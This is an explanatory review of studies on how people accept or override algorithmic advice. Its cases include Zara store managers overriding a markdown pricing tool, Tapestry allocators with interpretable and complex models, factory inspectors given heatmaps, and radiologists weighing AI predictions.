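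Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca tested both predictions on about 22,000 decisions from winter 2010, using a two-step regression. The first step estimates how likely a manager is to override a recommendation. The second estimates how far the manager's price is from the recommended one after an override, and corrects for overridden recommendations not being a random sample. Both steps allow for differences between countries, types of clothing and weeks of the sale.

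In countries where Zara owns its shops, each extra week of stock raised the chance of an override by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 39.0%. It also widened the gap between the manager's price and the tool's by 1.25% of the recommended price, from an average of 11.6%. The increases for franchises were similar, at 1.0 percentage point and 0.9% of the recommended price.

Managers overrode the tool in the way the old rule predicts, but the effect is small. A category with five more weeks of stock than another was about 5 percentage points more likely to have its recommendation overridden. Most of the 39.0% must have other causes, or come from parts of the old rule that this measure does not capture.

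The number of prices had a larger effect. In own-shop countries, each additional category within a type of clothing raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points and the gap between the prices by 2.6% of the recommended price. When managers overrode the tool, they typically ended up with one fewer category than it recommended.

By contrast, each additional category made franchise managers 1.5 points less likely to override the tool, with no clear effect on the size of the gap. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers relied more on the tool when they were busy. Own-shop managers all set their prices at Zara's headquarters in Spain, where colleagues could compare them, so they may have felt they had to prove themselves.

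This explanation is a guess, and the franchise result itself is uncertain. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *E-Companion to Believing in Analytics* reports extra analyses. In several versions that handle differences between countries in other ways, the effect of workload on how likely franchise managers were to override the tool could be due to chance. The own-shop result holds in all of those versions. A heavy workload therefore led managers of Zara's own shops to rely less on the tool, but it is less clear that it led franchise managers to rely on it more.

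### Two changes to the screen

The tool's designers modelled its screen on the old weekly reports, so stock and the number of weeks until it ran out remained prominent. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that this kept managers' attention on stock. They call this salience bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is easiest to notice. Managers can see unsold clothes in a shop, but they can't see the revenue lost through an early price cut.

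Zara changed the screen twice to draw attention to revenue. In summer 2011 it added the measure from the pilot, clearance revenue as a share of the stock's full-price value, on a scale from 0 to 100. In summer 2012 it added the manager's own score for the same type of clothing in the same week of the previous year. A manager who sees a score of 38 in the fourth week may not know whether that is good, but if last year's score was 34, she knows she is ahead.

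Showing franchise managers the revenue measure alone had no significant effect on how often they followed the tool's recommendations. After Zara added the previous year's score, the share they followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4% in winter 2010.

Zara made each change in every country at once, so no managers kept the old screen for comparison. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose franchise managers had gone from following 48% of recommendations to 60%, while own-shop managers went from 62% to 65%. The estimated effect would be the franchise managers' 12-point rise minus the own-shop managers' 3-point rise, or 9 points. Subtracting the 3 points removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a season in which the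 tool's prices were easier to accept.

The method gives the true effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Own-shop managers were an imperfect comparison because they saw the new screen too. They had also helped design it, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* adds that they were already considering the revenue measure before Zara displayed it. If the new screen led own-shop managers to follow the tool more, the estimate for franchises is too low. But the estimate is too high if franchise managers, who followed the tool less at the start, would have caught up somewhat anyway.

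Some of the checks in the e-companion support the result. The estimate is still about 9 points when limited to countries that already had the tool and to the sales immediately before and after the change. The researchers also tested for an effect in summer 2013, when Zara changed nothing, and found none.

Another check, called synthetic control, gave a smaller effect. For each franchise country, the researchers built a weighted average of own-shop countries that resembled it as closely as possible. Compared with these averages, franchise managers followed recommendations only 3.9 percentage points more often after the second change. But own-shop managers had followed the tool so much more often that no average closely matched the franchises. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca do not claim to have measured a causal effect with either method. The second change probably led franchise managers to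 follow the tool more often, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The increase came from the kind of decision Zara wanted to change. Franchise managers had often cut prices when the tool recommended keeping them. After the second change, the share of these cases in which they cut the price fell by about 21 percentage points relative to own-shop managers.

Compliance changed most among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least. It rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter of managers and 5.5 in the next, stayed the same in the third, and fell by 4.7 in the highest. Some of this would probably have happened without a new screen, since people with an unusually low score in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

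By winter 2013, managers were following more recommendations than in 2010, but still fewer than 70% on average. The revenue measure had also improved overall, but that comparison has no control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the tool.

### Habit, distrust or misunderstanding

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers were attached to their old rule. They call this status quo bias, a preference for the current way of doing things even when an alternative is better. Zara did not ask managers whether they trusted the tool or what they thought it was for, so the evidence for this explanation is the pattern of overrides.

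That pattern fits the franchises better than the own-shop countries. In franchises, 72% of overrides set a lower price than the tool recommended, as one would expect from managers who wanted to clear their stock. In own-shop countries, 42% of overrides set a higher price. The old rule can explain some of these, because it gives no reason to cut the price of something that will sell out in time. But wanting to clear stock cannot fully explain why managers there so often kept prices above the recommended level.

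Managers overrode the tool more when a category had more stock. General distrust of the tool would not explain this, but they could have distrusted it specifically in those cases. To follow a recommendation to keep the price of slow-selling skirts, a manager has to believe the tool's forecast of what a cut would achieve. If she doubts it, she might reasonably go back to a rule she knows.

The pilot offers more direct evidence of distrust. Caro and Gallien report that most of the rejected prices in Ireland came a week after a large forecast error. In one clothing group, the forecast was 35% too high. Managers suspected that the tool was recommending high prices because it overestimated demand, and in later weeks they rejected its prices whenever they differed from their own. This resembles the experiments in which people avoided a model after seeing it make mistakes, although the managers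 were experienced and the evidence comes from only a few decisions.

An inaccurate forecast can still lead to a good price. In the skirt example, €20 would still earn more than €15 if sales at both prices were 35% lower than forecast. But early pricing meetings at Zara focused on forecast errors, and Caro and Gallien describe an effort to shift the discussion to revenue. The forecasts for individual categories missed weekly sales by about 24% on average, so a manager who judged the tool by its forecasts would have had reason to doubt it almost every week.

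Managers may have misunderstood the tool's aim. If they thought it was supposed to clear the stock, many of its prices would have looked like mistakes. The effect of the second screen change fits this explanation, since the new information was about revenue and did not explain how the tool set prices. Explaining how a tool works is a different remedy, and its results have been mixed.

However, managers already had some information about the tool's aim. From the start, the tool displayed a revenue forecast with each recommended price and recalculated the forecast when a manager entered a different price. A manager who cut the price of the skirts to €15 could have seen the predicted revenue fall. Those who went ahead may not have looked at the forecast or believed it, and some may have known something about their market that the tool did not account for. Managers could also have understood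 the tool's aim and still believed that selling everything would earn the most. A clearer explanation of the tool would not necessarily correct that mistake about pricing.

The success of the second change does not rule out distrust either. A manager who followed the tool for a few weeks and saw her score rise above last year's would have had a reason to trust it more. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* recommends comparisons between seasons partly to build trust. The previous year's score could also have worked simply as a target to beat, without changing managers' beliefs about the tool.

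Zara could have tested these explanations by showing some randomly chosen managers how often the tool's prices had earned more than the old rule's, and giving others a plain explanation of why it can be worth leaving some stock unsold. If only the first group had then followed the tool more, the likelier cause would be distrust, whereas if only the second had, it would be a misunderstanding of the tool or of pricing.

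Managers may also have disliked leftover stock for its own sake. *Essays on Social and Behavioral Aspects of Apparel Supply Chains*, Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's dissertation, estimates managers' goals from the prices they set before the tool existed. The model that fit best assumed that managers wanted revenue but were also loss-averse, meaning that a loss bothered them more than an equal gain pleased them. It explained their prices 11% better than a model in which they cared only about revenue, and several times better than one in which they only wanted to clear stock. These results are preliminary and come from a very small dataset. If they are right, a manager could have understood the tool and trusted its forecasts but still cut the price to avoid being left with 200 skirts.

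## When seeing an algorithm's reasoning lowers or raises acceptance

Another remedy, not used in the screen change that worked at Zara, is to show users how a system reaches its recommendations, in the hope that they will follow advice they can understand. A company can do this with an interpretable model, one simple enough for users to inspect and understand. Or it can keep a complex model and add an explanation to each output, such as a coloured map showing which parts of a photograph most affected the result.

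*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians who work with AI, counts 53 studies in which explanations or information about uncertainty featured prominently. It reports both positive and negative effects. In an experiment at a fashion company, employees were less likely to follow a model whose workings they could see. In another experiment, at an electronics factory, inspectors followed correct advice more often when it came with an explanation.

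### Stock allocation at Tapestry

An allocator at a fashion company decides how many of each product to send to each shop before she knows what customers will buy. If she sends too few handbags, the shop runs out and loses sales, and if she sends too many, some go unsold.

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, ran a field experiment with two models that recommended these quantities. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, the New York owner of brands such as Coach and Kate Spade. One model was a weighted average of a product's sales over the previous three weeks, which an allocator could check with a calculator. The other was a machine-learning model that used patterns in 16 weeks of sales,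 as well as promotions and holidays, and allocators could not follow how it arrived at a number.

Allocators made half of their decisions with advice from the simple model and half with advice from the complex one. When they felt very uncertain, they accepted the complex model's recommendations more often than the simple model's, and their decisions turned out better. The complex model's extra data cannot easily explain this, because DeStefano and colleagues compared it with a simple model that performed about as well. Brown reports that overruling the simple model in these uncertain cases led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

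Suppose a shop sold 6, 9 and 12 of a handbag in the last three weeks, and the simple model gives the latest week three times the weight of the earliest:

recommended quantity = (1 × 6 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 12) / 6 = 10

An allocator who knows the formula can see that the 12 raised the result. She remembers a street festival near the shop that week, decides that the 12 was a fluke, and sends 7 handbags. If customers want 10, the shop loses 3 sales. The complex model would have given her only the 10. She might still have thought of the festival, but she couldn't have told whether the model had already allowed for it.

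### Overrating one's own understanding

To find out why allocators behaved this way, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten allocators, two managers and two of the developers). When the simple model made a surprising recommendation, allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong. They often made up a story connecting the model's inputs to its output, then overruled the recommendation because of that story.

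DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. The allocator rejects a recommendation because she believes she understands a complex process better than she does. She may understand the formula perfectly, since it is only an average, but she wrongly assumes that knowing where the 10 came from also tells her that 7 is a better forecast of demand. She does not know how accurate the model is compared with her own corrections.

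Some of these overrides may have been sensible. The simple model did not account for promotions, so an allocator who knew a promotion was coming had good reason to send more stock than it recommended. The fall in sales and revenue shows only that the overrides did more harm than good overall.

### Trusting the colleagues who tested the model

People need a reason to accept a model they cannot see into. The allocators knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing", after social proof, the tendency of people in an unclear situation to follow others who seem to know more. This would explain why the complex model did better when allocators felt uncertain. An allocator who is unsure how many handbags a shop needs may be reassured that people with the same experience have checked the model, while one who is sure has little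 use for anyone else's opinion.

The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to a combination of two causes. Allocators could not pick apart the complex model's reasoning, and colleagues had told them the model worked. An allocator persuaded this way trusts the model more without understanding it any better. Her trust is justified only as far as the testing was sound, and she might have trusted a bad model with the same endorsement.

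The experiment cannot show how much each cause mattered, because the models differed in their data, complexity and the part colleagues had played, as well as in how easily allocators could follow them. Allocators may have thought that three weeks of sales were too crude a basis for a forecast, in which case they rejected the model because it was simple rather than because they could see how it worked. The interviews support the researchers' account, but they come from ten allocators at one company. A cleaner test would give everyone the same model and vary only the explanation.

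### Heatmaps for factory inspectors

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In the summer of 2021, 48 workers, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, each inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. They had about ten seconds per photograph to approve or reject the board.

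An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 indicated a suspected defect. The researchers told workers that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. They randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

| Average result | Score only | Score and heatmap |
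|---|---|---|
| Correct AI assessments followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI assessments overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejected and the share of good boards that she approved. It is more informative here than the share of correct decisions, because a worker who approved every board would get 86% of decisions right without finding any defects, while her balanced accuracy would be 50%.

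Workers with heatmaps were better at following the AI when it was right and at overruling it when it was wrong, but nearly all of their gain came from following it. The AI found 92.9% of the defects and had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which means it missed two defects and raised three false alarms. Workers caught an average of 4.3 of these five errors without heatmaps and 4.8 with them. They mistakenly overruled about 13 of the 195 correct assessments without heatmaps and 3 with them, so the heatmaps prevented about ten cases of under-reliance per worker and half a case of over-reliance.

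With heatmaps, 73% of the workers did better than the AI would have done alone. Workers in both groups took about five seconds to decide on each board.

A heatmap shows a worker which part of a circuit board the AI flagged, so she can check whether it is a real defect, such as a missing component, or a false alarm caused by a speck of dust. If she sees only a score of 70, she knows that something may be wrong but not where, and if she cannot find it in ten seconds she may conclude that the AI has made a mistake.

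The heatmaps may therefore have helped mainly by showing workers where to look, rather than by helping them understand the AI better. Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no inspection experience. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, so most of the benefit evidently did not depend on expertise.

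### A weaker result with radiologists

Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The AI was less accurate here, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2%. Heatmaps again led the radiologists to follow its correct assessments more often (82.1%, against 72.4% without them). But the radiologists who saw heatmaps overruled 50.8% of its wrong assessments, compared with 57.7% for those who saw only the AI's score.

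The second difference is weak evidence of harm. The AI made only five mistakes on the 50 X-rays, so the gap is about a third of an X-ray per radiologist. Still, nothing here suggests that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's errors. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8% because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right.

One possible reason is that a lesion is harder to confirm by eye than a missing component. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow at the marked spot may still not know whether the AI is right, and the marking could make the shadow look more suspicious.

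The quality of the explanations may matter too. Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Participants in that experiment also saw a systematically biased AI, which may have reduced their trust in the explanations that were sound.

### Advice that works only for people who understand it

A heatmap helps with one board at a time, but users can also learn the general rule behind a system's advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) offers evidence on when that is useful. In its online experiment, participants played a hiring game with 25 fictional applicants. Whether an applicant was good or bad depended on their role, which only the participant could see, and their personality type (A to E), which was available only to the algorithm. All the engineers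 were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

The researchers compared several ways of turning personality types into hiring advice. One algorithm, Predictive, recommended hiring applicants of a given type if at least half of them were good. Another, Complementary, used the same rule but left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway.

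The two gave different advice only on type E. Its five applicants were two engineers, both good, and three others, one of whom was good.

| Advice on type E | Right decisions if the participant always follows it | Right decisions if she follows it except for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive: hire | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Complementary: don't hire | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A participant who followed every recommendation would get 19 of the 25 applicants right with Predictive and 18 with Complementary, but Complementary is the better algorithm for someone who knows when to ignore it.

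Participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time with no algorithm, 76.2% with the Predictive algorithm and 81.6% with the Complementary algorithm. But they overrode Complementary more often, in 25.6% of decisions compared with 19.7% for Predictive. A company that compared the two algorithms only by how often people followed them would have picked Predictive, even though it led to fewer right decisions.

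Two further designs gave no recommendation for types B and C, so participants had to rely on what they knew about the role. They made the right decision 78.8% of the time with the first design and 80.1% with the second. A perfectly rational user would have done best with the second, but participants did no better with it than with Complementary. McLaughlin and Spiess take this as a sign that people make worse decisions when advice is complicated.

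Every participant who had an algorithm also had an explanation of it, including a table of its recommendation for each type. The researchers asked them questions about how it worked, and 376 of the 961 got at least one wrong. These participants did as well with Predictive as everyone else, but only the 585 who answered every question correctly did even better with the other designs than with Predictive.

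After reading an on-screen explanation, 39% of readers still did not fully understand the algorithm, even though its advice fitted in a short table. Those who did understand it could work out which facts the advice took into account and which they had to consider themselves. This knowledge was more practical than that of the Tapestry allocators, who could see how the simple model worked but could not tell from this when their own information was good enough to overrule it.

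McLaughlin and Spiess did not randomly assign who would understand the algorithm, so some other difference between the groups might explain the result. Participants who answered every question correctly may have been more careful in general. They did no better than the others with Predictive, which counts against this explanation, although Predictive also required less thought. The game also gave participants more reliable information than hiring managers ever have, since participants knew for certain that every engineer was good.

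### Telling users where an AI is weak

In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, participants guessed people's incomes, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Participants working alone were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's predictions scored 79.0%, and those who also knew its overall accuracy scored 79.6%, but these differences could be due to chance. Information about each case clearly improved accuracy. Participants who saw the AI's confidence in each prediction scored 82.5%, and those who saw its accuracy for similar individuals scored 81.5%, both slightly better than the AI.

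None of this information showed how the AI reached its predictions. The researchers had considered showing participants the second model, a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions) that sorted profiles by how often the AI got them wrong. But the tree had 517 points, and they decided that even a single path through it might overwhelm people, so they displayed only the resulting accuracy figure. Although the information helped people use the AI better, the groups did not differ detectably afterwards in how well they thought they knew how it made its suggestions.

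However, people could not check the figures, and some were misleading. When the AI was wrong and the figure shown was low, the odds that people followed it were about 40% lower than among those who saw only the prediction. When the AI was wrong but the figure was high, the odds were nearly twice as high for people who saw its accuracy in similar cases, and nearly three times as high for those who saw its confidence. The figures were still useful overall, because the odds that people followed the AI when it was right were also about twice as high.

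Behzad and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ahn and colleagues that compared giving people information about a model's accuracy with making the model interpretable. Accuracy information increased people's trust in the model, while interpretability had no robust effect. Both had only modest effects on how well people performed.

### When users can check an explanation

An employee inspecting circuit boards can find out whether she is right sooner than one allocating handbags to shops. The inspector knows what a good board looks like, so she can usually tell within seconds by looking at the marked spot. The allocator can check the arithmetic behind a recommendation of 10 handbags, but not the forecast, and even later sales may not show her whether it was right. If she sends 7 and the shop sells all 7, her decision will look like a success, and she may never learn that customers wanted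 10.

An explanation can also be useful when nobody can check the answer immediately, if it shows that the system lacks a fact the user has. A participant in the hiring game who knew that the algorithm had no information about roles had good reason to ignore its advice on engineers. An allocator who knows about Friday's promotion has similar reason to depart from the three-week average. The festival gives her a weaker reason, because she is guessing how much it affected sales and the formula doesn't help her estimate this.

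For forecasts like Tapestry's, a record of past overrides might help more than a formula. A company could show each allocator how the quantities she changed had performed compared with the recommended ones, counting the sales a shop probably lost after running out. She could then see whether corrections such as the one for the festival usually helped. DeStefano and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only where the company eventually learns the right answer. In medicine, where an AI often gives a doctor a score with no reasoning to question, the right answer may not be known for months.

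## How radiologists discount AI they cannot question

Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from medical images, have used AI tools for years. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how 40 radiologists dealt with AI results that came without reasons. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours in three departments of a large American teaching hospital and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses.

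### Three departments, three tools

Each department had its own AI tool:

- In the chest department, the tool circled possible nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on CT scans of the lungs.
- In the breast department, it marked areas of a mammogram that it classified as malignant.
- In the children's department, it estimated a child's "bone age" from an X-ray of the hand, which helps doctors judge whether the child is growing normally.

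Radiologists made their own diagnosis first and then opened the AI's result. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's diagnosis in most of the cases the researchers observed. A colleague who disagrees can explain what she noticed, but these tools only marked a spot or gave a number. Radiologists often felt less certain after seeing the result.

Lung specialists dealt with this by going back to the scan. They zoomed in on the circled area, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring slices and compared older scans. One doctor checked three circled areas he had not marked himself, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation practices".

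Breast specialists usually glanced at the area the AI had marked and dismissed it. In the children's department, radiologists looked again at the same X-ray and textbook pictures, found nothing new, and mostly kept their first answer.

General attitudes to AI do not explain the difference, because all three departments were positive about adopting it. Published studies had also found each tool performed about as well as radiologists. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest other reasons. Breast specialists had the least time, with more than 100 patients a day and under three minutes for each. Lung specialists had the most detailed images to check, since a CT scan shows the chest in many thin slices, whereas a bone-age estimate relies on one X-ray.

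The third reason is that the tools did not all help with the part of the job that radiologists found hard. Lung specialists worried most about missing a nodule, and a circle on the scan addressed that worry. Breast specialists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant, and a mark with no explanation gave them little help. Pediatric radiologists found bone age easy to judge. They matched each X-ray to textbook pictures at one-year intervals, so an answer such as "11 years 8 months" only puzzled them.

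The departments differed in all three ways, so the study cannot show which mattered most. It also cannot show who was right, because it lacked full records of what later happened to the patients. Breast specialists came to see their tool as useless after years of dismissing its marks. Their low trust could be partly a result of ignoring the tool, since someone who rarely checks a tool's results has little chance to discover when those results are right.

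### An AI that beat most radiologists but did not help them

An experiment can show what radiologists lose by handling AI advice badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The latest version of the paper is from August 2026, but the AI model was from 2019. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), one of the experiment's two registrations, lists its dates as January to May 2022.

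Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. It gave a probability for each condition without explanation.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

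The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement would give 1. The AI reached 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Someone who combined the AI's predictions with a radiologist's judgement in the best possible way would have reached 0.88.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probability estimates were 18% closer to the AI's, but their average error did not clearly change, while seeing the patient's clinical history reduced that error by 4%.

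Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the judgment of those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

### What Bayesian updating would require

Extra information should not make a person worse off on average if she uses it correctly, since she can ignore what is useless. Bayesian updating is the rule in probability theory for how far new evidence should change a belief. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not.

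Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability of disease at 20%. Her odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The AI then gives the patient a high score. Overall, a score that high is 16 times as common among patients with the disease as among patients without it, so its likelihood ratio is 16. If the AI's evidence were entirely new to her, she would multiply her odds by 16 and get 4, which is a probability of 80%.

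But the AI examined the same X-ray, so its high score partly reflects the shadow she has already taken into account. She therefore needs a different likelihood ratio, calculated only from patients whose X-rays look like this one to her. Suppose that among those patients, a score this high is just 4 times as common in the sick as in the healthy. Her new odds should then be 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%.

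Agarwal and colleagues tested how far radiologists depart from this rule with the following model, given here in odds:

new odds = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's score)^b

If a person updates correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the person uses the likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap. The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. In the best-fitting version, *d* was 0.88, *b* was 0.26, and radiologists used the likelihood ratio that ignores the overlap.

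The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. At a weight of 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 16 has the effect of a ratio of about 2. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect.

For the patient with the high score, the model predicts that the radiologist would raise her estimate to only 38%, when she should raise it to 50%.

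Suppose a second patient has a similar shadow and the radiologist again starts at 20%, but the AI gives a middling score. Across all patients, a middling score is 4 times as common among the sick as among the healthy, because most healthy patients have clear X-rays and get low scores. But among patients with a shadow like this, the AI usually gives the sick ones a high score, so a middling score is only half as common among the sick as among the healthy. The radiologist should lower her estimate, but the model predicts that she would raise it.

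| | High AI score | Middling AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own probability | 20% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio, ignoring the overlap | 16 | 4 |
| Likelihood ratio, allowing for the overlap | 4 | 0.5 |
| Correct new probability | 50% | 11% |
| Prediction of the fitted model | 38% | 30% |
| Full weight on the AI, ignoring the overlap | 80% | 50% |

### Why more trust would not be enough

The harm comes from ignoring the overlap, which can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Underweighting the AI cannot explain the harm on its own. Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist who makes only that mistake still moves towards the correct answer but stops short of it, so the AI never makes her decisions worse.

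The experiment's results fit this account. In 22.5% of assessments, allowing for the overlap reversed the direction of the AI's evidence. Seeing the AI's prediction raised the average error in these cases by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In another 25.1%, the evidence pointed the same way and was at least as strong after allowing for the overlap, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining cases it rose by 0.032, so the average error across all assessments barely changed.

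The bottom row of the table shows what could happen if a hospital persuaded its radiologists to trust the AI fully without teaching them about the overlap. In both examples, the radiologist would end up further from the correct probability than she does now. Some discounting is reasonable when two assessments share evidence. A weight of 0.5 would give exactly the right answer for the patient with the high score, but the right weight varies from patient to patient.

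The estimate of 0.26 also depends on the model. In a version where radiologists do allow for the overlap, the estimate is 0.53. That version fitted the data much worse, but in both, radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own judgement.

### Accuracy, reasons and overlap

Few radiologists in this experiment discounted the AI because they did not know how accurate it was. Before they started, participants read how the AI had performed against radiologists in earlier research, saw 50 example X-rays with its predictions and had to pass a short test. Afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

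A radiologist who knows that an AI performs as well as radiologists in general still does not know whether it is better than she is. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 participants to see whether radiologists gain more from AI when they judge their own accuracy well. He measured the gap between each radiologist's confidence without the AI and how often she was right. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, a gap one standard deviation smaller went with an extra gain from the AI of about 0.5 percentage points, roughly as large as the average gain on his measure. This is a correlation, and in several of Martin's checks it could be due to chance.

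Another possible cause is that radiologists could not see the AI's reasons. Agarwal and colleagues did not test a version with explanations, so their experiment cannot show how much this mattered. At the teaching hospital, none of the three tools gave reasons, yet the lung specialists used theirs regularly. Missing reasons may matter less when a doctor can find the evidence herself. Heatmaps like those that helped factory inspectors could show a radiologist that the AI had reacted to a shadow she had already considered, but she still would not know how much the AI's score should add to her own view.

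Misjudging the overlap is a separate problem from both. Participants knew that the AI used only the X-ray, so they could have worked out that its evidence overlapped with theirs, but they had no easy way to know by how much. A radiologist could know exactly how accurate the AI is, trust it accordingly, and still mistakenly raise her estimate for the patient with the middling score. Neither a track record nor a general explanation of the AI would give her the understanding she needs to avoid this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reason badly about the evidence or reason well from mistaken beliefs about how the AI behaves.

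The researchers propose avoiding this problem by dividing up the work. The AI would decide the cases where it is confident, and a radiologist would decide most of the others without seeing its prediction. They calculated the results for cloudy areas in the lungs. If missing a case is harmful enough, radiologists would handle 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. Diagnoses would improve, and the hospital would save $4.90 of the roughly $10 it costs for a radiologist to read an X-ray.

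Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for this approach in a medical journal. Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence", according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025).

### Acceptance in everyday practice

More recent studies follow radiologists who use AI on real patients, in some cases for years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. An American hospital system introduced it at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and showed the suspicious area on a heatmap.

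Radiologists agreed with 84% of an AI tool's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected nearly 30% of positive results in the first year but only about 12% by the second, and the rejection rate then stayed roughly level. Reluctance to accept AI findings can fade with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether radiologists learned that the tool was usually right, began deferring to it too much, or worried about being held liable if they ignored it.

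Radiologists still differed widely in the fifth year. The typical radiologist rejected almost none of the positive results, while the most sceptical 5% rejected around half or more. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, because many radiologists read few of these scans and only about one scan in ten was positive. A radiologist who saw two positive results and rejected one would count as rejecting half.

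The AI system also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over its preview image. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of positive results, compared with 81% for both those who rarely looked and those who looked most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely looked bypassed the tool, while those who looked most often examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. The same rejection rate could therefore come from the habits of either the breast specialists or the lung specialists in the earlier study.

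These figures measure raw compliance, so they include clots that radiologists would have found without help.

A German study comes closer to measuring a switch rate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women whose mammograms were read with AI support between July 2021 and February 2023. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

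Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one diagnosis for every five accepted alerts. The study does not report how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, so the number of mistaken rejections is unknown.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women. They chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

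In most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed in 2019, breast specialists had to deal with unexplained marks. In Germany, the safety-net alert appeared for about one woman in 117. Radiologists there typically spent 99 seconds reading a mammogram when the safety net was involved and 16 seconds when the AI had tagged it as normal. The hospitals and tools differed, but radiologists may be more willing to look again when alerts are rare.

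False alarms are still a common complaint. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 American radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI that detects bleeding in the brain. About half (51%) trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two (3%) trusted it when it disagreed. Only 18% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI.

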